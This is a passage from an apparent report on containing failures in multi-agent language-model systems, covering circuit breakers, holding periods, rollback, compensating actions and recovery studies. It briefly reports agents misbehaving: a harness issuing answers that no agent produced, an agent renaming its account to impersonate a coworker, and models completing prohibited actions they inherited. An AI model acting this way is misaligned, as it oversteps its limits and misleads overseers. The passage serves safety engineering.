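To see why a system can't have all three, suppose that offices in Paris and London share a budget of $10,000 and the connection between them fails. An agent in Paris spends $8,000, and the system records the purchase because it must answer every request. An agent in London then asks how much is left. No message from Paris has arrived, so the London computer has the same information it would have if Paris had spent nothing. It must therefore give the answer that would be right in that case, $10,000, although only $2,000 remains. It can avoid the mistake only by not answering. Better software can't remove the problem, because the argument doesn't depend on how the software is written.

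Clocks help a little in keeping a system consistent when it must always answer. Gilbert and Lynch show that without clocks, such a system can't guarantee consistency even when every message arrives, because its computers can't tell a lost message from a late one. If the computers can measure time and know the longest a message can take, they can treat a longer silence as a lost message. The system can then be consistent whenever the network loses nothing, and use old information only after a loss. It can also limit how long the old information lasts once the connection returns.

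An operator can make the choice separately for each kind of action. An agent might continue to answer routine questions from an old price list but stop making payments. The operator can also reduce the need for contact by giving each office $5,000 in advance. The two agents then can't exceed the total, even if they never communicate. But the London agent can't make a $6,000 purchase during the outage, even if Paris has spent nothing.

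The theorem concerns only stored data, and language-model agents with identical data may still make different decisions.

### Circuit breakers and the Flash Crash

A circuit breaker halts activity when a measured quantity crosses a limit, even if everyone is still in contact. A well-known case comes from the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. American share indices were already down more than 4% that afternoon when they fell another 5–6% within minutes and then rebounded almost as quickly. This account comes from passages that TraderPlanet quotes from *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings* (2010), the official report by the staffs of the American futures and securities regulators, the CFTC and SEC.

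An investment firm used a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, futures that track the S&P 500 share index, to protect itself against falling prices. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell very quickly, bought the first contracts but then began selling aggressively. For a time they mostly traded contracts among themselves.

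This trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster. If the volume rose from 10,000 to 20,000 contracts a minute, for example, the program's sales target would rise from 900 to 1,800, even if no new long-term buyer had appeared. The program was designed as if heavy trading meant the market could absorb more sales, but much of that trading was a reaction to the program's own sales.

FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the program sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. At 2:45:28, an automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Selling pressure eased and more buyers appeared. Prices stabilised when trading resumed at 2:45:33, according to the passage of the report quoted in Drum (2010). The program kept selling until 2:51, by which time the market was rising.

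CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, says the pause gave traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. The company has an interest in saying so, and nobody can know what would have happened without the pause. However, prices recovered while the program was still selling, which suggests that giving buyers time to come in mattered more than ending the sale.

The pause covered only E-Mini contracts. A second shortage of buyers developed in individual shares at about 2:45, and more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at badly distorted prices. The SEC then worked with exchanges on rules to pause trading in a single stock if its price moved too far. For AI agents, the equivalent would be a circuit breaker for each important kind of action, since a limit on payments doesn't stop agents from deleting files.

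A pause also has to be long enough for someone to use it. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an official advisory committee thought a five-second pause had worked well in the Flash Crash but might be too short after major news. Trading programs can change their orders in five seconds, but a person reading agents' logs needs much longer.

### Where to set the limit

A low limit catches faults sooner but causes more false alarms. Suppose the number of refunds that agents issue each hour normally follows a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. A fault adds 25 wrong refunds an hour.

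| Limit per hour | Average time between false alarms | Average time to catch the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 120 refunds | 44 hours | 1.4 hours |
| 130 refunds | 31 days | 3.2 hours |

The lower limit causes about 16 more false alarms a month. If each costs $2,000 in lost work, the network loses $32,000 a month to catch a fault 1.8 hours sooner. With one fault a month, the lower limit is worthwhile only if the fault does more than about $18,000 of harm an hour. Wrong refunds of $100 each would cost $2,500 an hour, so the higher limit is better here. Neither limit would catch agents that sent the usual number of refunds to the wrong customers.

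Halting many agents at once has further drawbacks. A one-hour halt of the fifty agents leaves 600 actions to catch up on. If the agents can work 20% faster than usual, they need five hours to clear the backlog. Restarting them all together may overload the systems they share. Breakers in different organisations can also make a problem worse. If every trading firm's program stopped buying as soon as prices fell by 5%, each firm would limit its own losses but sellers would find no buyers. Operators can reduce these risks by halting only the affected group and restarting agents in stages, though a partial halt may miss agents that the error has already reached.

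Stopping one agent can also produce a false result. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied public records of failed runs by teams of agents. In 26 of 58 runs by Magentic-One, the model provider's content filter rejected a request and crashed the coordinator. In 25 of those 26, the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. A halted network should report that it has no answer, because another network may otherwise rely on an invented one.

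### Waiting before an irreversible act

A holding period delays an irreversible action so that people have time to find a mistake. Tomašev and colleagues give financial trades, database deletions and emails to outsiders as examples. Sometimes an operator can replace such an action with a reversible step. For example, an agent might mark a record for deletion, and a separate program could delete it a month later if nobody objects.

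The hold has to last at least as long as people take to find and stop an error. If that always took 95 minutes, a 60-minute hold would catch nothing. In practice the time varies. If it is exponentially distributed with an average of 95 minutes, a 95-minute hold catches 63% of errors, and catching 95% takes a hold of 4 hours 45 minutes. At the earlier rate of about five irreversible actions an hour, the longer hold would keep about 24 actions waiting at any time.

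Holding periods can create errors too. If an agent records that it has told a customer about a delay while the email is still on hold, other agents may act as if the customer knows. The record should mark the email as pending. A hold also achieves nothing if nobody looks at the waiting actions, as with the 40-second veto period on the OpenAI agents' message board. For the most serious actions, it is safer to require explicit approval than to let them proceed when nobody objects.

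### Checkpoints and rollback

If an error gets past these protections, an operator may be able to roll the system back to a checkpoint, an earlier state that was recorded. Rollback works best on things the operator controls, such as files and agents' memories. It discards any good work done since the checkpoint.

In a network, the agents' checkpoints have to be consistent with one another. Suppose agent A tells agent B at 10:05 that a supplier has agreed to a price, and the operator then returns A to its 10:00 checkpoint. B still relies on a message that A has no record of sending. The operator may have to roll B back as well, along with any agent that B has told. If all the agents have exchanged messages since their last checkpoints, rolling back one can mean having to roll back all the others.

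Computer scientists have long had methods for recording a whole network in a consistent state. However, *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) points out that such a record, or checkpoint, can still contain a document that has failed a check or a plan based on outdated assumptions, so the latest checkpoint may be a bad one to restore. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the median fault entered 18% of the way through, and the median gap before it became visible was 67% of the run. In a 100-step run with those values, the fault would enter at step 18 and become visible at step 85. With a checkpoint every ten steps, the last one without the fault would be at step 10, and returning to it would discard 75 steps.

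Restoring an agent's memory doesn't reverse what the agent did elsewhere. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to get information from a coworker named Alex Turner. It changed the name on its own account to Alex Turner, sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Resetting the agent would have ended the wait but left the account with the wrong name.

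*AgentRewind* (2026) restores an agent's working record and its surroundings together, but keeps a memory of earlier attempts so that the agent can learn from them. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) warns that some of those memories may no longer be true. For example, an agent that created a folder during the abandoned attempt shouldn't still believe after the rollback that the folder exists, but it should remember learning that a supplier's website rejects orders above 500 items.

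A restored agent may also repeat a payment that is no longer in its memory. An ordinary program can resend exactly the same request, which the receiving system can recognise as a duplicate. But as Wang and colleagues note, a language model writes the request afresh and may word it differently. The payment system can prevent a second payment by keeping a record outside the agent's memory and allowing only one payment per order.

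### Undoing an order, a payment and a shipment

When nobody can restore the earlier state, the operator needs a compensating action, a new act that offsets the old one, such as a refund. Suppose agent A orders 100 office chairs of the wrong model, agent B pays the supplier $8,000, and agent C pays a carrier $400 to ship them. An employee notices the error while the chairs are in transit.

The operator should first stop other agents from doing anything that relies on the order, such as promising the chairs to a branch office. The operator then generally undoes the actions from last to first.

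| Step | Repair | What the company can't recover |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Shipment | Have the carrier return the chairs | $400 for the outward journey and $400 for the return |
| 2. Payment | Claim a refund | $800, if the supplier charges 10% for returns |
| 3. Order | Close the order and record why it was wrong | The time lost before the right chairs arrive |

The reverse order matters because later actions depend on earlier ones. The supplier is unlikely to refund the payment until it knows the chairs are coming back, and it needs an open order to match the returned chairs with. Deadlines can justify an exception. If B's payment hasn't left the bank, cancelling it immediately is cheaper than asking for a refund later.

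The mistake costs $1,600 even if every step of the repair works. Suppose cancelling before payment would have been free, 1% of orders are wrong and a holding period would catch every wrong order. The hold would then save an average of $16 per order, so it would be worthwhile if the delay cost less than that. The company can't pay to undo some effects. If an agent had already emailed customers about the new chairs, a correction could inform them, but they would already have read the first email.

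Rolling back all three agents would make matters worse, because the chairs would still be on the road and A might order them again. The operator should keep the records of the original actions and add the repairs to them. If the carrier can't turn back, the chairs have to arrive before anyone can return them, and the record should show that a return is pending. If two agents try to repair the mistake, they might claim the same refund twice, so each claim needs the original payment's reference number.

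A saga, in database engineering, is a sequence of steps with prepared compensating actions. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, describes how Chang and Geng (2025) adapted sagas to planning by several agents, with separate agents to check the results. Preparing repairs also makes disputes less likely. After the Flash Crash, CME Group called for exchanges to settle uniform rules in advance on when to cancel or reprice clearly erroneous trades.

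### What tests of recovery have found

Research on recovery in networks of agents has produced many designs but few tests. The survey *Always-On Agents* has 435 entries, of which only 27 cover rollback, and it finds that none measured recovery. It proposes introducing faults, such as false facts or half-finished changes, and recording how often an agent recovers, how much work it loses and what resources recovery takes.

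The most direct evidence about failed teams comes from Wang and colleagues, who examined 95 failed runs from six systems. They judged that restoring the agents' own state to just before the fault would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or the stopping rule, so the restored agents would have repeated it. In some runs, for example, a manager agent had given its team a garbled version of the task.

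The agents' own attempts at recovery did worse. They responded to a problem in 34 runs, usually by trying again or making a new plan, but no response fully removed the error and only four removed part of it. New plans typically changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error was available before the final failure. Giving a restored agent that evidence might help more than letting it try again.

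These figures come from runs that failed, so they can't show how often agents recover. A language model (Claude) did the labelling, and Wang and colleagues have not yet had people check a sample. They also judged what a rollback would have achieved but did not perform one. Hardly any of the runs affected systems outside the test, so the results provide little evidence about undoing payments or emails.

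Quarantining a faulty agent may not stop an error if another agent takes over its work. Wu and colleagues tested four models on 20 tasks in which the agent inherited unfinished work that was heading towards a prohibited action. The models completed the action in 40% to 95% of cases, compared with 0% to 5% when they did ordinary tasks. The rates with inherited work were 5 to 45 percentage points higher than when someone asked for the action directly. Each model tried each task only once, and another model wrote the unsafe histories, which may differ from natural ones. Still, a replacement agent would probably be safer with the original instructions and a list of checked facts than with its predecessor's full history.

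Wu and colleagues also model quarantine and resetting mathematically. Both have the same effect on the spread as faster correction in the earlier contagion models. But the researchers didn't test containment in a working network or show that an outbreak would sustain itself. *From Spark to Fire* provides better experimental support for quarantine, though its defence held back single claims rather than isolating whole agents.

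Shutdown has even less experimental support. Reid and colleagues recommend that a coordinator pass a shutdown order to every agent it has started, that each agent have a limited lifespan in case the order doesn't arrive, and that operators cap the number of agents running at once. They also want reviewers to have the authority to cancel pending actions. The framework doesn't test these proposals. *Looking Forward* (Xing and Lin, 2025) lists automatic interruption, system-wide rollback and agents that repair coordination failures as problems for future research. The clearest evidence from practice is discouraging, since OpenAI's first shutdown missed one version of the model involved.
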